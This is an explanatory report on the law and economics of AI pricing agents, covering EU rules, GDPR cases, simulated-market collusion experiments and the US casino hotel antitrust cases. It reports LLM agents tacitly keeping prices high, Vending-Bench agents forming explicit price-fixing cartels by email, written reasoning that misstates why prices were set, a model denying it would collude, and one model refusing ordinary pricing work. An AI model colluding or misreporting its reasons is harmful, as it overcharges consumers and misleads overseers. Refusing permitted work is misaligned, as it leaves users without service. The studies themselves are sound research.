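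Under Article 86, a life insurer would have to explain to a customer what part its agent played in the decision and the main elements of that decision, but not every calculation behind the premium. Customers have this right to an explanation only where other EU law does not already provide it.

Under Article 99, a firm can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching Article 26 or most of the duties on providers. For small firms, the limit is the lower figure. The article as adopted in 2024 does not list breaches of Articles 27 and 86, so the penalties for those depend on national law. Regulators must consider whether a breach was intentional or negligent when they set a fine, so a firm's claim that nobody intended the result can reduce the fine even where it is not a defence.

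### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and the chapter on penalties since 2 August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The duties for systems in Annex III were due to follow on 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that a set of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days before that date. The amendments postponed those duties to 2 December 2027. AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, has until 2 August 2028.

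The delay came partly because Europe's standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that firms could use to show compliance. They published one, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest. Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who considers the Act's high-risk rules excessive, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU has only given itself more time and that its changes are mostly cosmetic.

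According to the European Commission's draft, a high-risk system already in use before the rules start does not have to comply until its design changes significantly. An insurer that introduces a pricing agent in November 2027 could therefore have fewer duties than a competitor that introduces the same agent a month later.

The amendments also help firms that want to test whether their prices differ by customers' ethnicity. Data protection law usually stops firms from using data on ethnicity. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists, among the main changes, a broader legal basis for processing such data to detect bias. Being able to test for a pattern weakens any later claim that no one could have known about it.

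### A breach of the Act and a customer's loss

The AI Act imposes duties of care on firms but gives an overcharged customer no claim for damages. Anyone can complain to the national regulator, which can order changes and impose a fine, but the fine does not compensate the customer. The European Commission notes in its guidelines on the bans that liability for harm depends on other EU and national laws. A national court might accept a breach of the Act as evidence of negligence. Consumer organisations can bring collective actions over breaches, but the right to compensation must come from another law.

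In 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about a high-risk system and, in some circumstances, presume that a firm's carelessness caused the system's output. This would have helped a customer whose premium came from a model that nobody can trace, although the customer would still have had to prove the carelessness and a loss that national law recognises. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally did so later that year.

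The new Product Liability Directive will apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects even without proof of carelessness. A manufacturer can still generally argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

But the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property, and lost or corrupted data. Under its preamble, neither a purely financial loss nor discrimination is enough by itself to create liability. If a faulty agent switched off a customer's boiler and the pipes burst, the customer could claim for the damage to the house, but the household that paid €450 too much for its oil cannot claim anything under the directive.

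### Unfair practices and undisclosed personalisation

The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is more useful to that household. It prohibits misleading and aggressive practices towards consumers. The European Commission points out that a regulator has to show only that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision, without having to show significant harm. Article 11 lets courts stop a practice without proof that the trader was negligent or acted intentionally. Since 2022, Article 11a has required member states to give consumers remedies, including compensation and, where relevant, a lower price or an end to the contract.

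A till price higher than the shelf price is an easy case under this directive. The oil price is harder, because traders are generally free to charge different customers different prices. The household could argue that the practice was aggressive. Courts would then consider whether the trader exploited a serious misfortune or circumstance "of which the trader is aware". The firm could answer that only its algorithm had connected small orders with a lack of money. The directive does not settle how a court should treat that answer. The court might treat the order records as the firm's own knowledge, or decide that a firm exercising proper professional care would have checked what its algorithm had learned.

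The firm may also have failed to disclose that it personalised the price. For sales made online, by telephone or at the customer's door, Article 6(1)(ea) of the Consumer Rights Directive requires the trader to tell customers, before they are bound by the contract, if it personalised the price "on the basis of automated decision-making". To give this notice, the oil firm only has to know that its algorithm uses each customer's data to set that customer's price, so not knowing what pattern the algorithm has learned is no excuse for omitting it.

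Like New York's notice, the European one does not have to state which data the trader used or whether the data raised the price. No notice is required if a price changes with demand for everyone, as many hotel prices do. The directive's requirement also excludes home rentals and passenger transport, including flights. Since June 2026, a similar duty has applied to financial services sold at a distance.

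### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts automated decisions more directly. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. A firm may still automate such a decision if the law allows it, the customer explicitly consents, or a contract makes it necessary. If the firm relies on consent or a contract, the customer can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

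In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, the Court of Justice had to decide who makes an automated decision when two firms are involved. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave the applicant a low score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision.

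The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. If only the refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not learn how SCHUFA calculated the score, because the lender did not know and SCHUFA would not have to explain.

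A vendor of pricing agents could be in SCHUFA's position if it calculates a personal price for each customer and recommends it to a shop that nearly always accepts. The vendor cannot safely rely on the shop's final approval to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. That approval doesn't help the shop much either if its employee clicks without considering the price. Each firm would therefore struggle to avoid Article 22 by attributing the decision to the other.

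Most prices will not affect anyone seriously enough for Article 22 to apply. An extra 50 cents for a can would not, for example. Guidance from European data protection authorities suggests that a personalised price could qualify if it is high enough to effectively bar someone from goods or services. A health insurance premium might be that high, as might the price of heating oil for a family that cannot pay it.

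If Article 22 does apply, the customer can also ask for meaningful information about the logic of the decision. A 2025 case concerned an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that a complicated formula was not an adequate explanation, but that showing how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. The shop that could not separate the effects of floor and hour would struggle to show that.

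Customers can claim compensation if a breach of the GDPR causes them loss, including financial loss. The firm avoids liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the loss. Customers still have to show that the firm breached the GDPR, and a high price is not a breach by itself.

### The planned Digital Fairness Act

A European Commission review from October 2024 concluded that EU law no longer protects consumers adequately online, according to AKD's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a law firm's overview. The problems included practices that use personal data to exploit people's vulnerabilities, according to the European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act*, a page that tracks the planned law. In *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC says it wants the new law to prevent unfair pricing and unfair personalisation.

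Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series Topic 3 Personalized Advertising and Pricing* projected a draft of the Digital Fairness Act in mid-2026, but the Commission's work programme scheduled it for the fourth quarter. The Parliament and the member states will then have to agree on the proposal. The AI Act took three years from proposal to publication.

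## Experiments in which pricing agents learn to keep prices high

A customer can also overpay because two firms' agents keep their prices high together, as in the example of the office shop and the corner shop. This tacit collusion is called learned collusion when pricing agents arrive at it without anyone telling them to.

In a real market, nobody can be sure what the competitive price would have been. Economists therefore study learned collusion mainly in simulated markets, where they can calculate that price.

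### The standard test market

Most of the experiments use the same simulated market or a close variant of it. Two sellers offer similar products that cost them $1.00 a unit. In each period, both set a price at the same time. Each then sees both prices and its own sales and profit, and the next period begins. A formula, which the sellers do not know, divides 100 potential customers between seller A, seller B and buying nothing:

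A's sales = 100 × w(A) ÷ (w(A) + w(B) + 1)

Here w measures how attractive a seller is to customers and equals e^(4 × (2 − price)). The 1 represents the option of buying nothing. If A cuts its price, w(A) rises and A gains customers, mostly from B.

Economists compare the results with two benchmarks. The first is the competitive price, also called the Nash price, at which neither seller could earn more in that period by changing only its own price. The second is the monopoly price, which a single owner of both sellers would charge. Garra (2026) derives both in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. Each price is the $1.00 cost plus a markup, which is 25 cents divided by a share of the customers. For the competitive price, that share is the 53 per cent who do not buy from a given seller, which gives $1.47. For the monopoly price, it is the 27 per cent who buy from neither seller,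 which gives about $1.92.

| A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit | Customers who buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | $1.47 | $22 | $22 | 94 |
| $1.92 | $1.92 | $34 | $34 | 73 |
| $1.65 | $1.92 | $41 | $20 | 84 |

Both sellers earn more at $1.92 than at $1.47, but either could earn even more for one period by undercutting the other. High prices can last only if neither does so, for example because each expects the other to retaliate.

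The usual measure of the outcome is the profit-gain index:

Index = (profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 if the sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 if they earn the monopoly profit. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, last updated August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in this market. Each seller earned $27.19 per period on average. The competitive profit is $22.29 and the monopoly profit is $33.75, so each seller earned $4.90 of the $11.46 difference, which gives an index of 0.43.

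The index measures sellers' gains rather than customers' losses. If both sellers charge more than the monopoly price, the index falls because so many customers stop buying, even though those who remain pay more.

### Q-learning and German petrol stations

Calvano and colleagues introduced this test market in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) and used it to study Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table with a score for each price it could charge in each situation, defined here as the pair of prices from the previous period. The score estimates the total profit that will follow from charging that price, with later profit counted slightly less. The program usually charges the price with the highest score, but it sometimes tries one at random, less often as time goes on.

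After each period, the program updates the score of the price it has just charged. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used this rule:

New score = 0.85 × old score + 0.15 × (this period's profit + 0.95 × best score in the new situation)

Suppose both programs have been charging $1.92, and one cuts its price to $1.65, a move with a score of $680. The cut earns $41, but the rival tends to respond by lowering its own price, so the best score in the new situation is only $640. The score for the cut falls to 0.85 × 680 + 0.15 × (41 + 0.95 × 640), or about $675. The program is now less likely to undercut, although nobody programmed it to expect retaliation.

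The programs in the 2020 study learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. When one cut its price, the other responded by lowering its own, and over several periods both returned to the high price.

The learning was very slow. Calvano and colleagues counted it as complete only when the program's preferred price in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 periods in a row. A shop that changed its prices once a day would take about 274 years to get through that last stage alone. Fish and colleagues add that competitors could easily exploit a program of this kind.

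Other economists doubt that the programs were colluding. Some have shown that similarly high prices can result if a program stops experimenting before it finds that a lower price would be more profitable. The program's design also matters, since one that can calculate what it would have earned at other prices may end up pricing competitively.

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Assad and colleagues (2024) looked at places with only two competing stations. According to a summary in Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), margins rose after both stations had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. We would expect this if the programs had learned to collude, since one program cannot keep prices high unless its rival does too. But we cannot tell from the margins what the software had learned, or whether people had set it up to follow the other station's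 prices.

### How one sentence changed the price

A language model is already trained, so it can start pricing at once. Fish and colleagues first had each of several models set prices for a monopoly, to test whether it could find a profitable price. OpenAI's GPT-4 came close to the most profitable price within 100 periods in all three of its runs. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its three runs, in one case because its advice could "potentially manipulate prices".

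The researchers then had two GPT-4 agents compete for 300 periods. Each agent saw prices and its own sales and profit for the last 100 periods, and could leave notes for its next turn. The agents could communicate only through their prices. Their instructions said that the top priority was to maximise the user's long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion or retaliation, or reveal that the competitor was a computer.

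The researchers tried two endings to these instructions, with 21 runs of each. Both told the agent to explore different pricing strategies. The first added that the agent should not "take actions which undermine profitability". The second allowed risky experiments and pointed out that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

Over the last 50 periods, the agents with the second ending charged $1.69 on average, about 15 per cent above the competitive price. The agents with the first ending charged significantly more, sometimes more than a monopolist would. Their profits came close to the monopoly level. A shop owner could easily have written either ending without thinking about competitors.

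The second ending told the agents only what they already knew. When the researchers asked agents with each ending whether a lower price would usually sell more, the agents said yes every time. The researchers also told agents that earlier profit is always better than later profit, which in theory should make collusion harder. But the average price hardly changed, and the agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars.

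To test whether concern about price wars kept prices up, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The next price was about 4 cents higher on average than in the original run. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about as much. These effects are small compared with the 45-cent gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, so concern about price wars probably explains only part of the result.

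The evidence of retaliation is also modest. With the first ending, an agent whose rival had cut its price by 10 cents typically charged about 1 cent less in the next period, compared with about a fifth of a cent less with the second. These averages come from ordinary play, so they do not show how an agent would respond to a large, deliberate cut.

In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) compared the reasons nine models gave for their prices with the patterns in those prices, and found that an agent's written reasoning is poor evidence of why it set a price.

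Newer models have not made the problem disappear. GPT-5.2, released two years after these experiments began, charged $1.79 on average with the first ending.

### When competitors use different agents

Real competitors may well use different models. Lee tested this case in a version of the market with four sellers, where the competitive price is $1.33 and the monopoly price is $2.05. The sellers used the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek, with almost no time to reason. Lee ran each combination of models 20 times, for 200 periods each time. The table shows some of the results.

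| Models in the market | Average price | Profit-gain index |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | $1.91 | 0.79 |
| Four Gemini | $2.29 | 0.72 |
| Four DeepSeek | $1.51 | 0.24 |
| Four GPT | $2.62 | −0.15 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | $2.08 | 0.92 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | $1.82 | 0.73 |
| One of each | $1.41 | 0.02 |

The GPT agents set the highest prices in the table, so high that the sellers lost more from losing customers than they gained from the higher price. Someone who looked only at the index would wrongly conclude that these agents competed fiercely.

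Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Across all combinations, the average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The market with one of each model was clearly more competitive than the average single-model market, but results for two-model markets depended on which models were in them. Because each combination was run only 20 times, Lee treats the overall pattern as better evidence than the result for any single combination.

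Much of the pattern comes from the models' opening prices. Every Gemini agent opened at $3.00 and every Claude agent at $2.50. They lowered their prices for about 30 periods and then almost stopped reacting to each other. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, however, the price stayed at $3.00 throughout, and each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. It is hard to call that successful collusion, because nobody gained from it and a cartel would have charged customers less.

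The seller that kept prices high was often not the one that profited most. When Gemini and DeepSeek agents shared a market, the Gemini sellers charged $1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers $1.79. The DeepSeek sellers won enough customers with their lower price to reach an index of 0.87, against 0.59 for the Gemini sellers. Fish and colleagues found something similar when they gave two GPT-4 agents different endings. The agent with the second ending charged less and earned more. Lee points out that this is a problem for any law that assigns liability by conduct, because the firm that gained most may never have raised a price, while the one that led prices up gained least.

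Keppo and colleagues studied other differences between sellers, mostly with a DeepSeek model that can run on a firm's own computers. They ran each market ten times for up to 1,000 periods.

| The two sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Both patient, meaning that they value future profit | 22% |
| One patient, one interested only in the current period | 10% |
| One able to see the other's past prices, one not | 7% |
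| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program that is still learning | 8% |

Differences in goals and data lowered prices much more than a difference in model size did. But these differences had a smaller effect when Keppo and colleagues repeated some of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Two patient agents charged 57 per cent more than the competitive price. The agents still charged 36 per cent more when only one was patient, and 42 per cent more when only one could see the other's past prices.

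The study also reports that collusion weakens as sellers join the market. Three agents charged 36 per cent above the competitive level, four charged 11 per cent and five charged 3 per cent. These figures understate the overcharging because they compare every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Lee calculates that the competitive price for four sellers is $1.33, so their average price of $1.63 was about 23 per cent too high, roughly the same as with two. For five sellers, the formula gives a competitive price of about $1.31, and the agents charged about 15 per cent more. Extra sellers did make it harder for the agents to settle on a price. Four agents took 542 periods on average, compared with 195 for two, and five never settled.

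### Instructions and penalties that lower prices

Since one sentence in an agent's instructions can raise prices, a different one might lower them. Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how. Two patient agents then charged $1.04 on average, barely more than the product cost them. The instruction worked, but few firms would want an agent that makes almost no profit. A regulator would also find it hard to check what instructions a firm really uses.

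*Institutional AI* (2026) tested a similar ban on pairs of agents that chose how much of each of two products to sell, instead of setting prices. The agents could collude by each leaving one product to the other. According to Lee's summary, the written ban did not reduce collusion, but a system that enforced rules from outside the agents did. The two experiments differed in their markets and in the wording of the ban, so a firm cannot assume that an instruction that worked in one of them will work in its own market.

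Garra compared three remedies with DeepSeek-V3.1 agents that had the first of Fish and colleagues' endings. Without any remedy, they charged $1.73 on average.

- A warning in the instructions that someone was monitoring the market reduced the average to $1.58, but six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive price.
- A penalty reduced it to $1.51. The simulation subtracted expected damages from the profit it reported to each agent, and the damages grew the longer the agent overcharged. The agents did not know about the penalty and saw only that high prices earned less.
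- A third seller, which set random prices around $1.47, reduced it to $1.33, slightly below the competitive price for that market.

Each remedy had seven runs, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the penalty suggests that a deployer could itself subtract the likely cost of fines and damages from the profit its agent tries to maximise.

### Agents that can email their competitors

In all of these price-setting experiments, the agents could communicate only through their prices. Andon Labs, the company behind the office shop, also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which models manage vending machines. In its Arena mode, several models compete at the same location. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel in this mode.

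Later models differed in their behavior. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to raise prices together with a competitor, writing that this was "risky and probably against the rules". *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs' account of the test, attributes such refusals to fear of the consequences more than to ethics. When Claude Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it was the only one of the three to initiate price collusion. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* adds that the model formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

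In a run that Andon Labs published in the summer of 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 managed competing vending machines for a simulated year. They could email each other under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes. Opus 5 still finished with the most money.

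The agents proposed and accepted a minimum price in words, so this is not tacit collusion. Such an exchange would leave much better evidence than the GPT-4 experiments did. A firm whose agent sent such an email could say that no employee had agreed to anything, but its own system would have a record of the offer and the replies. A deployer can prevent this more easily than learned collusion, by not letting its pricing agent write to competitors or by having someone read the messages.

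### Whether the markets are too simple

An obvious objection to these experiments is that their markets are much simpler than real ones. Costs never change, nobody launches a new product, and both sellers can see each other's prices perfectly. Customers follow one formula and have no loyalty or habits. No manager overrules a price. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their market leaves out much of the complexity of real ones and that they tested only one length of game.

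Prices also stayed above the competitive level in less tidy versions of the market, where demand varied at random, one product was better than the other, or the agents had different instructions. This makes it less likely that the result depends on one artificial detail, but it does not show that the effect would persist in a supermarket with 30,000 products and weekly promotions.

Some of the simplifications probably make collusion look easier than it is. For example, even random prices from Garra's third seller, a newcomer, were enough to end the overcharging. Other simplifications make collusion look harder, since real agents may have email and real firms may buy the same software or market data. The simulations resemble some real markets much more than others. Two petrol stations that sell nearly the same product and post their prices on large signs are fairly close to the test market,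 and Assad and colleagues found higher margins in that setting.

The experiments are good evidence that language-model agents can keep prices high without being told to, but weak evidence of how often this happens or how much it costs customers. Proving that a particular shop's agent had overcharged would require evidence from that shop's own market.

### What a deployer could have known

The experiments matter when a firm accused of negligence claims that no one could have known this could happen. Economists have shown publicly since 2020 that learning programs can keep prices high together, and since 2024 that ordinary language models can do the same when told only to maximise long-run profit. Competition authorities have noticed, and in May 2026 Daniel Glad, a senior official for criminal enforcement in the US Justice Department's antitrust division, said that "'The model did it' is not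 compliance" in a speech quoted by Fish and colleagues.

A large retailer that gives such an agent control of its prices, in a market with one or two visible competitors, can no longer plausibly say that the risk was unknowable. It could argue more narrowly that it could not have known its own agent would behave this way in its own market. The experiments give this argument some support, because the outcome depended on the agent's model, one sentence of its instructions, and the competitor's model, which the retailer probably cannot find out.

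Even a careful retailer could miss the problem in testing. If it had tested Lee's DeepSeek agent only against copies of that agent, the retailer would have measured an index of 0.24 and seen prices close to the competitive level in half of the runs. If its competitors then used Gemini, its agent's index could have been 0.87.

But a retailer that ran no tests can hardly rely on the limits of testing. Garra's full set of experiments cost about $100. For a similar amount, a firm could test its agent against several models, using its real instructions and costs, and repeat the test when the model changes. It could also check whether the agent in its shop still tries lower prices and whether it lowers prices when costs fall.

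Asking a pricing agent whether it will collude does not test whether it will. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4, through ChatGPT, whether it would lead a seller to collude, it answered that it would not. They describe merchants who ask in good faith, get the same answer, and still overcharge their customers.

How much testing is reasonable depends on the firm. A court is unlikely to expect the owner of a corner shop to read economics papers or build a simulated market. It might well expect the vendor to do so, because the vendor knows the agent better and can spread the cost over all its customers. The owner would be in a weaker position if the vendor had warned them, or if they had noticed both shops' prices rising together for no apparent reason.

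The experiments are less useful as evidence under a law that requires knowledge or recklessness, because they do not show what anyone at the firm knew. They also cannot prove the agreement with a competitor that section 1 of the Sherman Act requires.

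## Casino hotels that shared pricing software

Rivals can form an agreement under section 1 of the Sherman Act without speaking to each other or signing anything. Hotel guests in Las Vegas and Atlantic City have claimed that casino hotels formed such an agreement by using the same pricing software. One federal appeals court rejected the Las Vegas claim in August 2025, and another revived the Atlantic City claim in July 2026.

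### Agreements and parallel prices

Section 1 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Read literally, it would prohibit ordinary contracts, because a laundry that promises its Friday capacity to one hotel cannot sell that capacity to another. The Supreme Court has long read the section as prohibiting only unreasonable restraints. A claimant must therefore prove that the defendants made an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably.

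To find an agreement, courts look for a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Prices that move together are not enough, because rivals can arrive at the same price separately. Suppose a casino hotel rents 800 rooms a night at $125, and each occupied room brings in another $60 from gambling, for a total of $148,000. If the hotel cut its price to $115 and won 100 bookings from its rivals, it would take in $157,500. But if the rivals matched the cut the same day, the hotels would only share a few extra visitors. This hotel might then rent 820 rooms and take in $143,500, less than it did before the cut. If the managers all expect their rivals to match a cut, they each leave the price at $125. Keeping prices up in this way without an agreement is called tacit collusion, and it is lawful.

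A claimant who has no direct evidence of an agreement must therefore show "plus factors" as well as parallel conduct. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), the Atlantic City decision, the Third Circuit gives a non-exhaustive list of three types, which are evidence that the defendants had a motive to conspire, evidence that they acted against their own interests, and evidence of a traditional conspiracy, such as an exchange of assurances. In a market with few sellers, motive and actions against self-interest can be weak evidence. The manager who passes up the $115 price seems to lose $9,500 a night, but that loss is real only if rivals would not have matched the price.

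Once there is an agreement, how a court judges whether it is reasonable depends on its type. Under the per se rule, agreements among competitors to fix prices or divide up a market are illegal even without proof that they harmed the market, and defendants cannot justify them by pointing to benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

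A software vendor does not compete with the hotels it serves, so a hotel's contract with its vendor is not an agreement among competitors. Claimants can still try to prove a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which the vendor is the hub, the hotels are the spokes, and an agreement among the hotels is the rim. Without a rim, the hotels have only separate contracts with the same vendor, and the per se rule does not apply.

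### The software and the stage of the cases

The Rainmaker Group developed the software in both cases. Cendyn, which sells technology to hotels, bought Rainmaker in 2019. The main program, GuestRev, continuously receives a hotel's prices and occupancy and recommends a price for each room at least once a day. Another program quotes prices for groups, and a third collected competitors' public prices. In both cases the guests alleged that recommended prices could go straight into a hotel's own system, that staff needed special permission to override them, and that Cendyn said its clients accepted 90 per cent of its recommendations.

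No court has found that any of this is true. The defendants in both cases asked the trial judge to dismiss the claim at the outset. At that stage, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they make an illegal agreement plausible. The claimants do not have to show that an agreement is probable, but they must allege enough facts to expect that discovery, in which each side hands over documents, will produce evidence of one.

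### Why the Las Vegas claim failed

The Las Vegas guests sued Cendyn and the operators of hotels including Caesars Palace, Wynn and Treasure Island. One of their two claims, the hub-and-spoke claim, was that the hotels had agreed among themselves to license Cendyn's software and follow its recommendations. The trial judge dismissed it because the guests had not alleged enough facts to infer such an agreement. The guests appealed the dismissal and then abandoned the point.

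The remaining claim in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025) was that the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn had together inflated room prices on the Las Vegas Strip. Judge Carlos Bea of the Ninth Circuit therefore had to assume that the hotels had not agreed with one another. He held that the guests had to show the licences themselves caused a restraint on competition in hotel rooms.

Bea found no such link. The licences left every hotel free to set its own prices and use other software, and they did not reduce the hotels' incentive to compete. He compared Cendyn to a market research firm that tells every hotel on the Strip that guests like to sleep late. The hotels might all start selling late check-outs and charge more, but each would still want to take guests from the others. Bea also held that a price rise after a hotel signs a contract does not by itself show harm to competition.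 If it did, a hotel that hired a painter and later raised its rates might have to defend those rates in court.

The comparison with market research is imperfect. A hotel that learns that guests sleep late must still work out its own price, whereas a vendor that advises every hotel on the Strip could in principle base its advice to each one partly on what it recommends to the others. But the guests had not alleged that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another, and Bea noted that his analysis "might change" if they had alleged that it shared such data among the hotels.

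The guests also argued that the software had led the hotels to rent fewer rooms at higher prices instead of filling them. Bea answered that economists assume firms try to maximise profit, and that a firm doing so on its own does not harm competition. The guests could not succeed by adding the licences together either, because none of the licences restrained competition in hotel rooms.

The American Antitrust Institute filed a brief supporting a rehearing, in which it objected to the causal link that Bea required, according to its *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* (2025). The Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case on 11 December 2025, according to Law360's case page, *Gibson, et al. v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al*. The Supreme Court declined to review the case on 20 April 2026, which ended the appeal but does not mean that the Court agreed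 with Bea.

### What the Atlantic City guests allege

The Atlantic City guests sued Cendyn and several casino hotels, including Caesars, Harrah's, Tropicana, the Borgata and the Hard Rock. They say the hotels adopted the software at various times between 2004 and 2018, and that all were using it to set prices by June 2018.

According to the guests, each hotel's computers sent Rainmaker its current prices and occupancy, which were not public. The algorithm processed these "along with" the same data from competing hotels, worked out a price for each hotel several times a day, and uploaded it automatically. Hotels were supposed to override a price only in times of "need and extreme circumstances", and Cendyn scored them on how often they did. The guests say the hotels accepted 90 per cent of the recommended prices.

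Casino hotels traditionally kept their rooms cheap because guests spend money gambling. The guests rely on state figures to show that this changed:

| Period | Rooms rented or occupied | Prices or revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2019 | Occupancy fell 8% | Room revenue rose about 22% |
| 2019 to 2022 | Hotels rented 5% fewer rooms | Hotels charged 25% more for them |

Average daily prices rose by about $15 to $60 from 2017 to 2019, depending on the hotel. The Hard Rock, which opened in 2018, is an exception. Its prices show no clear trend, and its occupancy mostly rose.

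The earlier figures are better evidence than the later ones. American consumer prices rose by more than 14 per cent between 2019 and 2022, so inflation alone could account for over half of the 25 per cent increase. Inflation cannot explain much of the increase before the pandemic. Hotels with more empty rooms each year would normally be expected to cut their prices, but these hotels raised them.

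### From parallel conduct to an agreement

The trial judge in New Jersey dismissed the claim in September 2024 because, in her view, the alleged conspiracy lacked an agreement among the hotels themselves. The Third Circuit reversed on 29 July 2026. It first found two kinds of parallel conduct, which were sufficient at least in combination. The hotels had all used the software during the same period, and their prices had risen together while occupancy fell.

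The hotels objected that they had not acted in parallel because they had signed up over fourteen years. They cited *Burtch*, an earlier case in which the Third Circuit found that lenders' decisions about a customer's credit, spread over many months, were not parallel enough. The judges replied that those lenders had also made different decisions, since some refused credit, some reduced it and some increased it. The Atlantic City guests relied on what the hotels did from 2018 onwards, when all of them were using the software and letting it set their prices. They did not claim that the conspiracy began when the hotels bought it.

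The Third Circuit added in a footnote that software which adapts to new data can make collusion possible after a firm adopts it. A hotel that installed Rainmaker in 2004, before its rivals did, had nobody to collude with through the software. Once its rivals also supplied data, the same program might be able to coordinate all their prices. The adoption dates may therefore be irrelevant, or may affect only how strong the evidence of a conspiracy is.

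The footnote matters for any pricing agent that learns, because a firm cannot rely indefinitely on how the agent behaved when the firm bought it. But a change in the software could amount to an agreement only if the hotels knew about it and went along with it, and the court relied on other allegations to show that they did.

As plus factors, the guests say the hotels had a motive to collude because they had been in financial trouble since the 2008 recession, in a market that had few competitors and was hard to enter. The Third Circuit accepted that such facts may show only that a market is prone to tacit collusion. It gave more weight to the hotels' failure to cut prices, since a casino hotel with empty rooms also loses the money that people staying in them would have gambled. Keeping prices up could work only if each hotel was confident that its competitors would not undercut it, and the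 judges could "think of no other explanation" than collusion.

Tacit collusion is another explanation. The $125 hotel has the same reason to fill its rooms, since each one brings in $60 from gambling, but its manager keeps the price up for fear that competitors would match a cut. Software that tracks prices constantly lets competitors match cuts faster. The Third Circuit points out that cartels can use real-time monitoring to catch members who cheat, but the same monitoring makes a price cut less attractive to a hotel that has no agreement with its competitors. The argument that the hotels acted against their own interests therefore depends on how much gamblers spend and how quickly competitors respond, and the guests will need evidence on both.

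The exchange of data is harder to explain innocently. Courts treat exchanging information with competitors as a practice that can make price fixing easier, though it is not illegal in itself. The guests allege that each hotel knew its recommended prices drew on the other hotels' private data as well as its own, and knew that the others understood this too. A hotel that ordinarily keeps its occupancy secret would take a risk by giving it to a vendor that uses it to advise competitors. The risk makes more sense if the hotel expects those competitors to supply their own data and follow the same advice.

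The guests also quote a former Cendyn vice-president, who wrote in a trade publication in May 2020 that hotels should avoid a "race to the bottom". They say that Cendyn led hotel staff in discussions about how to avoid price wars. The article is weak evidence of an agreement by 2018, because it appeared two years later, during the pandemic. If the discussions took place, they could be much stronger evidence, depending on who attended and when.

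### Two readings of one complaint

The trial judge had found that the same complaint never clearly alleged that the software pooled the hotels' data. In her view, the guests had gone to "extraordinary lengths" to imply this without stating it. In *Third Circuit Revives Pricing Algorithm Collusion Claims Against Casino Hotel Owners*, a commentary from the law firm Holland & Knight, Kully and Kadoura (2026) argue that the Third Circuit read the complaint more generously because the court was suspicious of pricing algorithms in general. They write that such claims will be easier to bring if other courts take the same approach.

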